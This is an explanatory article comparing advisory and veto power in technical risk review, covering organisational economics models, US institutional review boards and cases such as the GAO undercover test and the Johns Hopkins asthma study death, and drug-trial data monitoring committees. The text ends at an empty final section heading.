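# Advisory and veto power in technical risk review: which review bodies have stopped risky projects

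## What advisory and veto power are, and how to tell whether a review body has stopped anything

Technical risk review is the practice of asking people who do not run a project to judge how much harm it might do. Hospitals, drug companies, dam owners, laboratories, nuclear agencies and AI developers all use some form of it. Review bodies, the groups and officers who do the judging, differ in what they can do once they have reached a judgement. In the United States, for example, a drug trial cannot lawfully enrol anyone until an ethics board, formally an institutional review board or IRB, approves it. Once the trial is running, a data monitoring committee may look at the results as they come in. If the drug seems to be killing patients, the committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the company decides whether to stop.

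The ethics board has veto power, which means it can stop a project from starting or continuing, and going ahead anyway would break a law, a contract or a binding rule. The monitoring committee has advisory power, which means it can make recommendations that someone else may lawfully reject. That decision-maker is often the proponent (the person or organisation that wants the project to go ahead), but it can also be a regulator (a public agency with legal power over the proponent). The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees* limits committees that advise the US government to giving advice, unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, and leaves every decision on a committee's report to the President or a federal officer.

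### Five questions about any review body

Few bodies sit squarely at one end or the other. Five questions place a body on the range between them.

1. What is the default? If the body says nothing, does the project wait or proceed?
2. Who may override the body?
3. Must whoever overrides it explain the decision, or publish it?
4. What is the penalty for ignoring it?
5. Who appoints its members and pays for its work?

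A study has to wait for an ethics board's approval, so a slow, understaffed or undecided board holds up research. The same problems at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that reviews the safety of the US government's nuclear weapons plants, do not hold up construction. The board monitors the construction of new plants and sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, but under the U.S. Code neither its actions nor its failure to act may delay or prevent construction.

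The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB Functions and Operations* lets hospital or university officials reject a study that their ethics board has approved, but not approve one that it hasn't. A trial's sponsor can override its monitoring committee, even though the sponsor's own product is under review. Some vetoes can only delay a decision. *Advisory Counterparts to Constitutional Courts* (Elmendorf, 2007), a law-review article on advisory public bodies, describes how Britain's Parliament in 1911 replaced the House of Lords' power to block bills with a "suspensive veto", which the House of Commons can override after a modest interval.

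The nuclear board looks weak on the first two questions and much stronger on the third. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), it must send the Secretary of Energy a draft for comment at least 30 days before issuing a recommendation. PolicyRisk's *Board recommendations*, a plain-language digest of that provision, adds that the board must then promptly make the recommendation public, along with any letters from the Secretary. Monitoring committees work in near secrecy, with good reason, because doctors and sponsors might run the trial differently if they knew the interim results. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which the agency still lists as draft guidance, suggests that sponsors limit the release of interim data until they have accepted or rejected a recommendation. Outsiders may never learn that the committee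 made one.

A sponsor that runs a trial without ethics approval breaks federal regulations, but one that rejects its monitoring committee's advice breaks no rule merely by doing so, since the guidance is not binding. It does risk an informal penalty, because the FDA may ask for the committee's records when the trial is over, and the sponsor usually wants the FDA to approve the drug.

The sponsor also sets up the monitoring committee and pays its members, and the FDA asks that they have no other significant financial ties to the sponsor. Funding matters even where a body's legal independence looks solid. Elmendorf describes the Law Commission of Canada, a statutory advisory body whose proposals included replacing the country's voting system. Stephen Harper's government cut off all the commission's funding without repealing the act that created it.

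### Formal and real authority

A review body can have excellent rules and still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their account, real authority goes to whoever has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that choosing blind is a mistake. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate wants. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because on average his choice is better for her than a blind guess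 or no project. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although he has no right to decide.

In a hypothetical case, a board fully understands 30% of its files and proponents understand 90% of theirs. The proponent's choice prevails when only the proponent understands the file, which happens 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time, even though the board signs every approval.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that a superior rubber-stamps more when she is overloaded or the project is urgent. The more subordinates she has to watch, the less she learns about each. In their model, a project with a short useful life gets a more cursory check because each week of checking uses up part of its value. A busy committee facing a launch date has both problems.

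Aghion and Tirole also work out when a subordinate will share what he knows. Sharing makes his superior better informed, so she overrules him more often. He shares when their aims are close enough that he expects to do better under her informed choice than by getting his own way, and otherwise keeps quiet. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule always gains from telling her more in the basic model, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would survive in richer versions. Applied to risk review, this means that a veto may not always be better, because a proponent who fears it may tell the review body less than he would tell an adviser.

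Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that an uninformed superior prefers the subordinate's project to nothing. Risk reviewers are often in a different position, because a burst dam is much worse than no dam. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the plausible projects would do the superior real harm and she can check the evidence once she has it. She can then use her formal power to get the information she lacks, by refusing to sign until the subordinate hands over evidence that rules the harmful project out. This only works if the project waits while she asks and if she can verify the evidence, so it does little about a worry that an engineer has never written down.

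### What advice can do that a ruling cannot

Elmendorf makes a different case for advice, comparing constitutional courts, which can strike down laws, with bodies such as human rights commissions, electoral commissions and anticorruption agencies, which investigate and recommend but cannot block legislation. Elmendorf sees four advantages in the advisory bodies. They can design a remedy, such as a new oversight scheme with a budget, while a court can do little more than remove the offending law. They can find out more, because they can commission studies, hold hearings and consult insiders, and many can compel testimony. They can safely have more independence than a court, because a body that cannot block anything poses little threat to elected government. And on some subjects, especially after a scandal, they can persuade the public directly, enough that politicians accept reforms they dislike.

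The point about remedies carries over only partly to dams and drug trials, because a body with a veto can often do more than approve or reject. An ethics board, for example, may require changes as a condition of approval. The point about independence seems stronger, because a company that would never give outsiders the power to stop a billion-dollar project might well let them look at everything and speak freely. Elmendorf's commissions publish their advice, and voters can punish politicians who ignore it. A panel of engineers that reports in confidence to a dam's owner can persuade only the owner, so it matters a great deal whether an override becomes public.

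Elmendorf says the main weakness of advisory bodies is that people can ignore them. Many of the existing commissions seem to have little political influence. Some have gained influence through publicity. The early investigations of the US Commission on Civil Rights got wide press coverage and helped to frame the first modern civil rights laws, and anticorruption inquiries in Ghana and New South Wales forced senior officials to resign. But a body that gains influence by exposing others has a reason to look for scandal. Other bodies have a power to delay, as the Lords do, which keeps an issue in public view for longer. Elmendorf describes the whole article as informed conjecture, and its evidence is a set of examples, with no count of how often advice worked.

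### A model with two reviewers

A toy calculation, in which every number is invented, gives some idea of what a veto adds to advice and what information adds to either. The idea comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Sah and Stiglitz. It examines how the arrangement of judges who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones changes the total number of mistakes. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), a shorter paper, explains that if a project needs a yes from two equally good judges in a row, its chance of acceptance is the single-judge chance squared, so both bad and good projects get through less often.

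Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed projects are dangerous and 900 are sound. The proponent screens them first and passes 30% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the sound ones. That lets 30 dangerous projects through and wrongly drops 90 sound ones.

An independent reviewer with the same skill and a veto would then examine each surviving project afresh. The reviewer would pass 30% of the 30 dangerous projects, or 9, and refuse 10% of the 810 remaining sound projects, or 81, raising the total of sound projects lost to 171.

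If the reviewer has no veto and the proponent heeds its objections 80% of the time, the reviewer still objects to the same 21 dangerous projects and 81 sound ones, but stops only 16.8 and 64.8 of them on average. As a result, 13.2 dangerous projects go ahead and 154.8 sound ones are lost.

In the final case, the reviewer has the veto again but sees only the proponent's own evidence. That evidence has already convinced the proponent, so it will probably convince the reviewer too. If the reviewer passes 80% of the dangerous projects that the proponent passed, 24 get through.

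| Arrangement | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Sound projects lost |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent alone | 30 | 90 |
| Independent reviewer with a veto | 9 | 171 |
| Independent reviewer who advises, heeded 80% of the time | 13.2 | 154.8 |
| Reviewer with a veto who sees only the proponent's evidence | 24 | 90 or more |

A well-informed adviser can do better than an ill-informed reviewer with a veto. In this case, the proponent would have to ignore more than 70% of the adviser's objections before the adviser did worse. When both have the same information, a veto prevents more danger than advice does, but it also blocks more sound projects.

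The veto stops 21 dangerous projects and 81 sound ones, nearly four sound projects for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if the danger is a flood above a town, but it may not be if the danger is an upsetting questionnaire. Advice heeded 80% of the time has the same ratio, because the proponent in the model is equally likely to ignore right and wrong objections. Real proponents are more selective. One who can tell a good objection from a bad one would lose fewer sound projects under advice than under a veto. One who ignores whichever objections are most expensive to fix could do far worse than 13.2.

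The model also assumes that the proponent screens just as hard when someone else is checking. Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 working paper, an earlier version of the same article, gives reasons to doubt this. When judges can choose how strict to be, each sets a lower bar if both must approve a project than if either can approve it alone, partly because the first judge knows that someone will check. If the proponent here relaxed and passed 50 dangerous projects, the independent reviewer would let 15 through, which is worse than 9 but still half of what the proponent would have passed without a reviewer.

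It is a more serious problem if a refused proponent can try again elsewhere. Sah and Stiglitz's main comparison is with an arrangement in which approval from one of two reviewers is enough. With the same invented skill levels, 51 of the 100 dangerous projects would go ahead and only 9 sound ones would be lost. A veto system moves toward this arrangement when proponents can take rejected projects to a second reviewer.

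The working paper also compares requiring two approvals for a project with letting it proceed by default unless one judge vetoes it. If communication takes no effort, the same projects survive under both rules. If it takes effort, the results differ, because under the veto rule a judge who objects has to get the message to the others, and the project proceeds if the message is late or lost.

### Why counting refusals misleads

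The number of projects a review body has refused is a poor guide to how many disasters it has averted. In the toy model, the independent reviewer with a veto sees 840 projects and refuses 102 of them, about 12%. Of those 102, 81 were sound, so roughly four refusals in five are mistakes. Sound projects outnumber dangerous ones 27 to 1 by the time they reach the reviewer, so even a low error rate on sound work produces many mistaken refusals. Yet the system cuts the number of dangerous projects by 70%, so a list of good projects that a board blocked is a poor argument for abolishing it.

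A low count of refusals also has two opposite explanations. Proponents may learn what the reviewer objects to and fix or withdraw those 102 projects before submitting them, in which case refusals drop to zero and the public is at least as safe as before. A board that signs everything unread also has zero refusals. Aghion and Tirole ran into this problem when they considered how to measure real authority. They wrote that one could count how often superiors overrule subordinates, but would have to correct for "self-censorship", in which a subordinate never proposes his preferred project because he knows it will not go through. They offer no method for the correction, but they suggest looking at the decisions themselves and asking whom they benefit. A version of that works for review bodies. A board that never refuses anything is probably having an effect if proponents keep submitting designs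 that they have spent money to make safer.

Accident statistics don't solve this problem. In the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the effect of safety rules is inherently hard to assess when the rules are meant to prevent catastrophes that are already rare. If 100 dams each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, one failure is expected per century, and it would take several centuries of records to show that a safety body had halved the risk.

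This leaves individual, documented cases. A halt is a refusal, suspension, termination or delay caused by a review, and most of the difficulty is in showing that the review was the cause. To count as evidence of a halt, a case needs a project that the proponent meant to start or continue, a dated objection or refusal from the review body, and a later stop or postponement. It also needs an order, the proponent's own stated reason, or the finding of a later inquiry to connect the objection to the stop. Timing is not enough, since companies also abandon drugs for lack of money and owners postpone building work for many reasons. The body need not have had a veto, so a trial that a sponsor ends on its committee's advice also counts as halted.

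A project that goes ahead on schedule after a board demands changes does not count as a halt, even though the changes may have saved more lives than a refusal would have. A project that its proponent withdrew before any decision counts only if drafts, letters or testimony show that the proponent expected an objection and withdrew for that reason. This rule will miss many real successes, most of them at the bodies that proponents take most seriously.

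Known overrides, where someone goes ahead against a review body's stated objection, lean heavily towards the ones that ended badly. After a disaster, investigators dig out the memo that the managers ignored, but when nothing goes wrong, usually nobody looks for it. A project that a board refused never ran, so in most cases nobody finds out whether it was one of the 21 or one of the 81.

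## Institutional review boards: research that may not start without approval

Institutional review boards (IRBs), the ethics boards that judge research on people, have one of the clearest vetoes of any review body. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, begins its history with a syphilis study that the US Public Health Service started in 1932. The study followed hundreds of African American men, some infected and some not. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress required institutions seeking federal health funding for research on people to set up IRBs.

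### What a board may do

The current rules, *Protection of Human Subjects* in the Code of Federal Regulations, cover research on people that a federal agency funds, conducts or regulates, apart from exempt categories such as most anonymous surveys. Research that a federal agency supports may not begin until the institution has certified that a board reviewed and approved it. Separate FDA rules in the Code give the same powers to boards that review trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds the trials. A privately funded study of a new surgical technique may fall outside both sets of rules.

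A board needs at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no tie to the institution. Members must sit out the review of any project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board may approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. Approval requires a majority of the members present, so a tied vote blocks the study.

To approve a study, a board must find that its design is sound and exposes participants to no unnecessary risk. The remaining risks must be reasonable given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy, so they should not refuse a study because someone might misuse its results.

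A board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. University or hospital officials cannot overrule the board. The only way around its decision is for the head of a federal department or agency to waive the rules for a particular study or class of studies, which normally requires publishing the waiver with a justification.

Boards keep their veto after a study starts. They review riskier studies at least once a year, and they may suspend or end their approval if the researchers break the board's conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Between reviews, a board depends on the researchers' reports, although a big drug trial may also have a data monitoring committee watching the results.

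Under expedited review, the chair or one experienced member can approve some kinds of minimal-risk research alone. That reviewer cannot disapprove a study and must send doubtful ones to a full meeting.

### One study from submission to vote

*IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes a case from an interview with Thomas Harter, chair of the board at the US hospital group Emplify Health-Gundersen. A researcher there wanted to test whether a pain drug used during surgery would reduce shoulder pain afterwards, and submitted a protocol, the document that sets out what will happen to whom. The study went to the full board.

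Scientific reviewers on Harter's board noticed that earlier studies had examined the same question and found that the drug made no significant difference. The board invites researchers to the meeting whenever a study goes to the full committee, so members could ask the researcher directly why their patients should take part in a trial whose question already seemed settled. The researcher asked to explain in the protocol how the new trial differed, and the board agreed to delay its vote.

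Under the University of Illinois' written procedure, *IRB Actions to Approve or Disapprove Research*, a board has four choices. It can approve a study as submitted, or approve it on condition that the researcher accepts specific minor changes, which the chair can then check alone. If the open questions bear directly on the legal criteria for approval, the board tables the study and the full membership must review it again. A majority can also vote to disapprove the study, for example because the risks outweigh the benefits or because the design is too poor to support any conclusion.

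A tabled study cannot begin, so for the time being tabling stops the researcher as firmly as a refusal. A board can refuse a study only by majority vote, with written reasons and a chance for the researcher to respond, but it can table one with little more than a list of questions. If the researcher at Gundersen had given up when the study was tabled, the board's records would have shown no refusal.

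### How often boards refuse

Outright refusals are very rare in the older counts collected in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. The most useful count, by Rowan Chlebowski (1984), covers 12 months of decisions by one board at a university teaching hospital. Of 168 new protocols, the board approved 27.9% without comment and 64.4% with comments, deferred 7.7%, and disapproved none.

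The board deferred 13 studies because the design seemed unlikely to answer the research question, lay members doubted that participants had enough protection, or the consent form had major problems. Researchers resubmitted nine of them and got approval, and dropped the other four. The board therefore refused no studies but delayed about one new study in thirteen. It may also have stopped the four dropped studies, 2.4% of the total, but the National Academies don't explain why the researchers dropped them.

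Bradford Gray and colleagues (1978) ran a much larger study, sampling 61 institutions and interviewing more than 2,000 researchers whose proposals had gone to a board between July 1974 and June 1975. Boards changed half of the projects or asked for more information about them, and approved 44% unchanged. Data were missing for the remaining 6%. A 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards found that 34% had never modified or rejected a project. Robert Cleary (1987) asked the heads of political science departments what had happened to their protocols. The 54 who replied reported that boards had cleared 159 protocols unchanged, cleared 22 after changes, and denied none.

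| Study | What it counted | Approved unchanged | Comments, changes or questions | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, 1974–75 | Projects at 61 institutions | 44% | 50% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Chlebowski, published 1984 | 168 new protocols at one board | 27.9% | 64.4% | 7.7% (13) | 0 |
| Cleary, published 1987 | 181 political science protocols | 159 | 22 | No separate figure | 0 |

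These figures are about forty years old or older, and the two zeros come from a single hospital and from a field whose research rarely injures anyone, so they can't be used to estimate a current national rate. They are consistent with the rules, though, which let a board that dislikes a study ask questions and leave the researcher to fix the study or give up.

### Three boards and a fictitious device

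In 2008 GAO investigators tested how carefully boards check the submissions they receive. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how his team had invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address and a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence. The company's device was for women recovering from surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

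The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the printed record of a March 2009 hearing, describes the protocol in more detail. A surgical team would pour a litre of the product, which the investigators named Adhesiabloc, into a woman's abdomen at the end of an operation. The protocol did not specify what made up 97.5% of the product.

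The team sent this protocol to three independent boards, which belong to no hospital or university and review research for a fee. It chose boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork. One asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and an employee there later called the protocol "awful". Another asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of that board said the board had voted unanimously to reject the study, which the member called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators could not answer the two boards' questions and withdrew the protocol from both.

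Coast IRB, a company in Colorado Springs, asked only for changes that would make the consent form understandable at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody at Coast checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of it. According to the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, the doctor mainly responsible for the review wrote that a lack of FDA approval would not change the recommendation, and the board's chair voted yes without reading the full protocol. Five months later, after the committee had asked for documents, Coast's staff worked out within hours that the proposal was fake.

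Coast evidently had the means to investigate and the legal power to refuse, but it relied on the proponent's own evidence. At the hearing, Representative Ed Markey read out the voting record that Coast had given the committee. It showed that Coast had approved all 356 proposals over five years, with only one of 2,492 individual votes against. Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, disputed the total, saying that Coast had approved more studies and that internal audits had reversed some approvals. The Adhesiabloc file is much better evidence than the unbroken approval record, which proves little alone because Chlebowski's board also refused nothing in its year.

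Joanne Less, an FDA official, pointed out that the trial still could not lawfully have started, because a significant-risk device needs the FDA's approval as well as a board's. But the investigators had forged the FDA clearance, and Less conceded that the agency would not necessarily know if a sponsor failed to come forward.

The investigators also set up a fake board, with a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to approve adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) registered the fake board, and the department accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. OHRP had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 applications of this kind every month.

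In April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five serious violations. Coast stopped approving new studies and stopped recruitment into existing ones. It then decided to close and move its roughly 300 active trials to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*. Research & Development World reported that about 3,000 researchers were affected. Some of the trials were presumably fine, and recruitment in them stopped only because their review board had lost its credibility.

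### Choosing one's board

Kutz believed that a real device company could have ignored the other two boards and relied on Coast. People in the field call this IRB shopping. It works because each board can refuse only its own approval, and the proponent needs approval from just one. If, for illustration, one board in three would approve a particular bad study and each judged independently, a proponent who had to accept the first board's decision would get approval 33% of the time. The chance would be 70% with three tries and 87% with five. GAO's three boards were not a random sample, so the one-in-three figure is not an estimate of how often boards approve bad studies.

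In 2002 the FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier boards' decisions, but it withdrew the idea in January 2006 after receiving 55 public comments. Less told the subcommittee that the agency had seen no real reason to think board shopping was a concern, that companies sometimes go to several boards to start sooner, and that a trial with 40 sites would have overwhelmed 40 boards with one another's decisions. Coast then cited the withdrawal in its advertising. It also offered a coupon for a free first review, worth $1,300, and told customers they could compare Coast with another board at the same time. Dueber said the coupon predated his tenure. He called shopping a problem and wanted a shared database of submissions.

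A multi-site trial now raises fewer of the difficulties that worried the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, US institutions that work together on a federally supported study must normally rely on a single board, which the funding agency chooses or accepts. That board would have only one history of earlier reviews to read, so a duty to disclose refusals looks considerably less burdensome than it did in 2006, at least for those studies.

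The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants researchers to have more choice of review board. University researchers usually have to use their own institution's board, which IFP argues faces no pressure to be quick or clear. IFP also thinks independent boards may protect people better, because they see hundreds of similar trials and do not answer to a university that employs the investigator. Its main example is the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to gain, the university depended on that company for research money, and most of the people overseeing the trial were on the university's faculty.

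Both kinds of board have a conflict of interest. University boards review their colleagues' work, and independent boards review the work of customers they could lose. IFP argues that voluntary accreditation, which the largest independent boards hold, keeps standards up. That may well be true of those boards, but accreditation doesn't stop a researcher from hiding an earlier refusal when applying to another board. Letting researchers choose their board seems much safer if each new board can see the previous board's decision.

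The question is becoming more important because independent boards reviewed 48% of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, according to GAO.

### The Johns Hopkins asthma study

A university board can also fail when researchers haven't picked it for being likely to approve their study. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for a Johns Hopkins study of how deep breaths relax the airways. She was the third volunteer to inhale a chemical called hexamethonium, and she died.

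OHRP (2001) told the university on 19 July that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published work linking hexamethonium to lung damage before the board approved the study. A routine database search or a recent textbook would have turned it up. The board also did not know that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only, and it had no information on the toxicity of the inhaled chemical in animals. The consent form called hexamethonium a "medication", although the FDA had never approved it for inhalation.

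The researchers also broke the terms of the approval. They changed the solution and the equipment that delivered it without asking the board. The first volunteer had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers gave the chemical to other volunteers before those symptoms had cleared and before telling the board.

OHRP also found wider problems with how the Hopkins boards worked. A subcommittee handled most new studies, and the full boards neither heard them presented nor discussed them. The asthma study was approved this way, although it was too risky for expedited review. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings, and OHRP suspected that two boards could not handle the volume of research. The boards were in the position of the overloaded superior that Aghion and Tirole describe, and real authority passed to whoever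 wrote the proposal.

On the same day, OHRP suspended its agreement with Hopkins and several affiliated institutions, which needed it to do federally supported research on people. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reports that the suspension affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants. People already in a study could continue if that was best for them, but researchers could not enrol anyone new without special permission.

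On 22 July OHRP (2001) reinstated the agreement with conditions. Studies could resume if they had qualified for expedited review or if a full board had properly discussed and approved them in the past year. The others stayed suspended until a board had done so. Hopkins promised a third board for its main medical campus and had to send monthly progress reports.

OHRP's suspension did halt research, and OHRP gave the reason in its letters. But it acted after a death, and the review board had approved the one dangerous study, which it had the power to stop. Nearly all of the studies that stopped had nothing to do with hexamethonium.

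Hopkins had sent OHRP a report on its procedures in December 2000, seven months before the suspension. OHRP later wrote that neither this report nor the boards' written policies had shown that most studies bypassed board meetings. It learned this only through a three-day visit that included interviews and tapes of meetings.

### How much anyone knows about the boards' work

Federal inspections of review boards are rare. The US has about 2,300 boards. GAO reported in 2023 that OHRP aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, and that the FDA had averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At the FDA's rate, an average board would be inspected about once every 17 years. Neither agency had done a risk assessment to determine whether it was inspecting enough boards.

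Inspectors check whether boards follow the rules, but neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect participants, partly because there is no validated way to measure it and partly because researchers, sponsors and others share the job. GAO recommended annual risk assessments and a search for ways to measure effectiveness, and the health department agreed. Since the undercover test, OHRP has added a notice to its web pages saying that registration does not mean it has judged a board competent.

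Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz (1982) sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major universities. Each protocol had ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form. Of the 22 boards that took part, a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms but disagreed about what was wrong with them. The chair of one board replied that judging scientific design was not the board's job.

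That disagreement continues, although the rules require risks to be minimised through sound research design. Kusterbeck describes a study in which Michael Wilkes and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, read the written procedures and related materials of 35 non-profit institutions and one for-profit board. Of these materials, 57% covered how researchers would measure outcomes, 53% covered reducing bias, and 10% covered controlling for confounders (other factors that could explain a result). Wilkes says that often nobody examines the science behind a proposed trial. The study looked only at written materials, though, and a good reviewer may check for bias even if no form mentions it. Harter thinks smaller boards have the most trouble judging scientific merit, and that some local boards look less closely once a national board has approved a study.

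### Delay and required changes

Many researchers would say that months-long delays to harmless work are the bigger problem. IFP found that review had delayed some important research by more than a year, though the research raised no real ethical concern. In the worst case, review took two and a half years for a rare-disease study that used only stored samples. The university steered the researchers towards a staff member who wrote applications for them, and the first draft took six months.

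IFP also cites an influenza vaccine trial in which hospitals that handed review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, against 121 for the others, and an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths. A delay does that much harm only when the treatment works and doctors are waiting for the result. IFP's worst cases are probably poor evidence of the typical wait, and its figures for university-style boards come from a single Veterans Affairs hospital between 2009 and 2011. But making every project wait for approval does some harm by delaying the safe ones, and nobody totals that harm.

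Defenders of the boards can reply that most of a board's effect comes from the changes it requires, rather than from refusals and delays. The old counts partly support this. Boards changed or queried half of the projects in Gray's sample. In the same survey, 69% of biomedical researchers agreed that review had improved the quality of research at their institution at least to some extent, and nearly everyone agreed that it had protected participants.

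But most of the changes were to consent forms, and Gray and colleagues found that the altered forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. The change Coast required to Adhesiabloc was also to the wording of the consent form. A count of required changes can therefore mislead as badly as a count of refusals, so it makes more sense to ask what the changes were.

Some clearly alter what happens to people. Harter's board reviewed a mental health survey and asked for a plan to identify and contact anyone whose answers showed a high risk of self-harm. Sara Huston, who sits on a board in Chicago, described a study of sudden infant death that would put cameras on cribs. Her board deferred it until legal and privacy experts had advised on questions such as whether courts could use the recordings in child abuse cases.

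IFP blames much of the delay on federal punishment. Between 1998 and 2002, the health department suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Hopkins. Universities responded by hiring compliance staff whose main incentive was to keep their own institution from being punished next. A suspension can cost an institution millions of dollars, but the board faces no penalty for delaying a study. That would help explain the rare-disease case. Federal rules would normally have exempted the study or let one reviewer approve it, so most of those two and a half years came from the university's own procedures.

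## Data monitoring committees: advice that can end a drug trial

An ethics board approves a trial before anyone knows whether the drug works. During the trial, the board normally sees only blinded figures, which combine the patients taking the drug with those taking a placebo, or dummy treatment. These figures can hide harm from the drug. A doctor who sees a heart patient have a heart attack can't tell whether the drug caused it, because some heart patients have heart attacks anyway. Someone therefore has to compare the two groups while the trial is still running.

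The people running a trial are badly placed to judge its early results, because knowing which group is ahead could change how they run it. In 1967 outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed giving the job to a formal committee. According to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), they reasoned that people closely involved in a trial might not be fully objective about its early results. At first, mainly government agencies used these committees, in large trials of treatments meant to prevent deaths or heart attacks. Drug companies rarely used them until the 1990s.

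### Current guidance

The FDA's 2006 document is still its final guidance, because the 2024 draft that would replace it has not taken effect. Both documents leave the final decision to the sponsor. In 2006 the FDA allowed for rare exceptions, but expected that it would "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make.

In 2006 the FDA wanted sponsors to keep committees for riskier or larger trials, because committees add cost and complexity. By 2024 it was describing committees in rare-disease and early-stage trials, and some that oversee every trial of one drug. It strongly recommends a committee where participants risk death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. Under both the FDA's guidance and Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials that regulators revised in 2025, the committee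 recommends and the sponsor decides.

NIH, which funds many trials, is going further. In May NIH (2026) held a public webinar on modernising its 1998 monitoring policy, and on 2 November it published a draft. CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, a summary by a company that trains researchers, says the draft would extend monitoring plans from trials to all the clinical research NIH supports, almost two-thirds of which is not trials. Work with participants could not begin until an NIH institute had approved the study's plan. Comments are open until 6 January 2027.

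### Setting the stopping boundary

The sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial for it, usually chooses a data monitoring committee's members. Most are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. The FDA advises against appointing the trial's own investigators or people with strong views about the treatment. It also warns against defining independence too strictly, because the people who know most about a drug have usually worked with someone developing it.

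The members and the sponsor then agree on a charter, which sets out when the committee will meet and who will see which data. They also agree on a statistical plan, which usually includes a stopping boundary. The FDA may ask to see both before any interim analysis.

A stopping boundary limits the false positives that come from checking a trial's results repeatedly. Suppose a drug has no effect, so deaths fall at random between the drug group and an equally large placebo group. A statistician who checks once, at the end, using the usual 5% test, will wrongly find a difference in about one trial in 20. If the committee also applies the same test halfway through, the error rate rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced checks, it is about 14%.

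The boundary is how big the difference must be at each check to justify stopping. Statisticians set it before anyone sees the results, keeping the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. One common version, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, is very strict early on and relaxes as evidence builds up. In a trial that will end after 200 deaths, with one check after 100, it requires a gap of 28 deaths at either point. To stop halfway, the committee would need a split of at least 64 to 36, although 60 to 40 would pass an ordinary 5% test. At the end, 114 to 86 would be enough.

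The committee doesn't have to recommend stopping the trial when the drug crosses the boundary. The drug may be saving lives but also starting to damage livers, for example, and the FDA expects members to use their judgement. Committees also need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A 60 to 40 split in the drug's favour would not end this trial at halfway, but the same split against it might.

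### From the meeting to the sponsor's decision

For each review, a statistician, ideally one with no role in running the trial, prepares a report in two parts. The open part covers matters such as recruitment and how many patients have dropped out. The closed part gives deaths, side effects and benefits for each treatment group. It often labels the groups A and B in case a copy goes missing, and the statistician sends the key separately. The FDA thinks members should have access to the key, because they can't weigh a drug's risks against its benefits without knowing which group took it. Some people think members should never have it, because they would judge the results more objectively without it.

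Representatives of the sponsor and the investigators may attend the open session to answer questions and share outside information, such as the results of a similar trial. They then leave, and the members discuss the closed report with only the statistician present.

Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue, and the FDA suggests the written report can be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." The committee can also recommend changing the trial, pausing recruitment until it has resolved some doubt, or stopping the trial. When it does, it gives the sponsor its reasons and only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. In *Good news and bad news?*, a talk to European statisticians, Gallo (2020) explains that major recommendations generally go in confidence to designated managers who have no part in running the trial. Those managers decide what to do.

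### What it costs a sponsor to refuse

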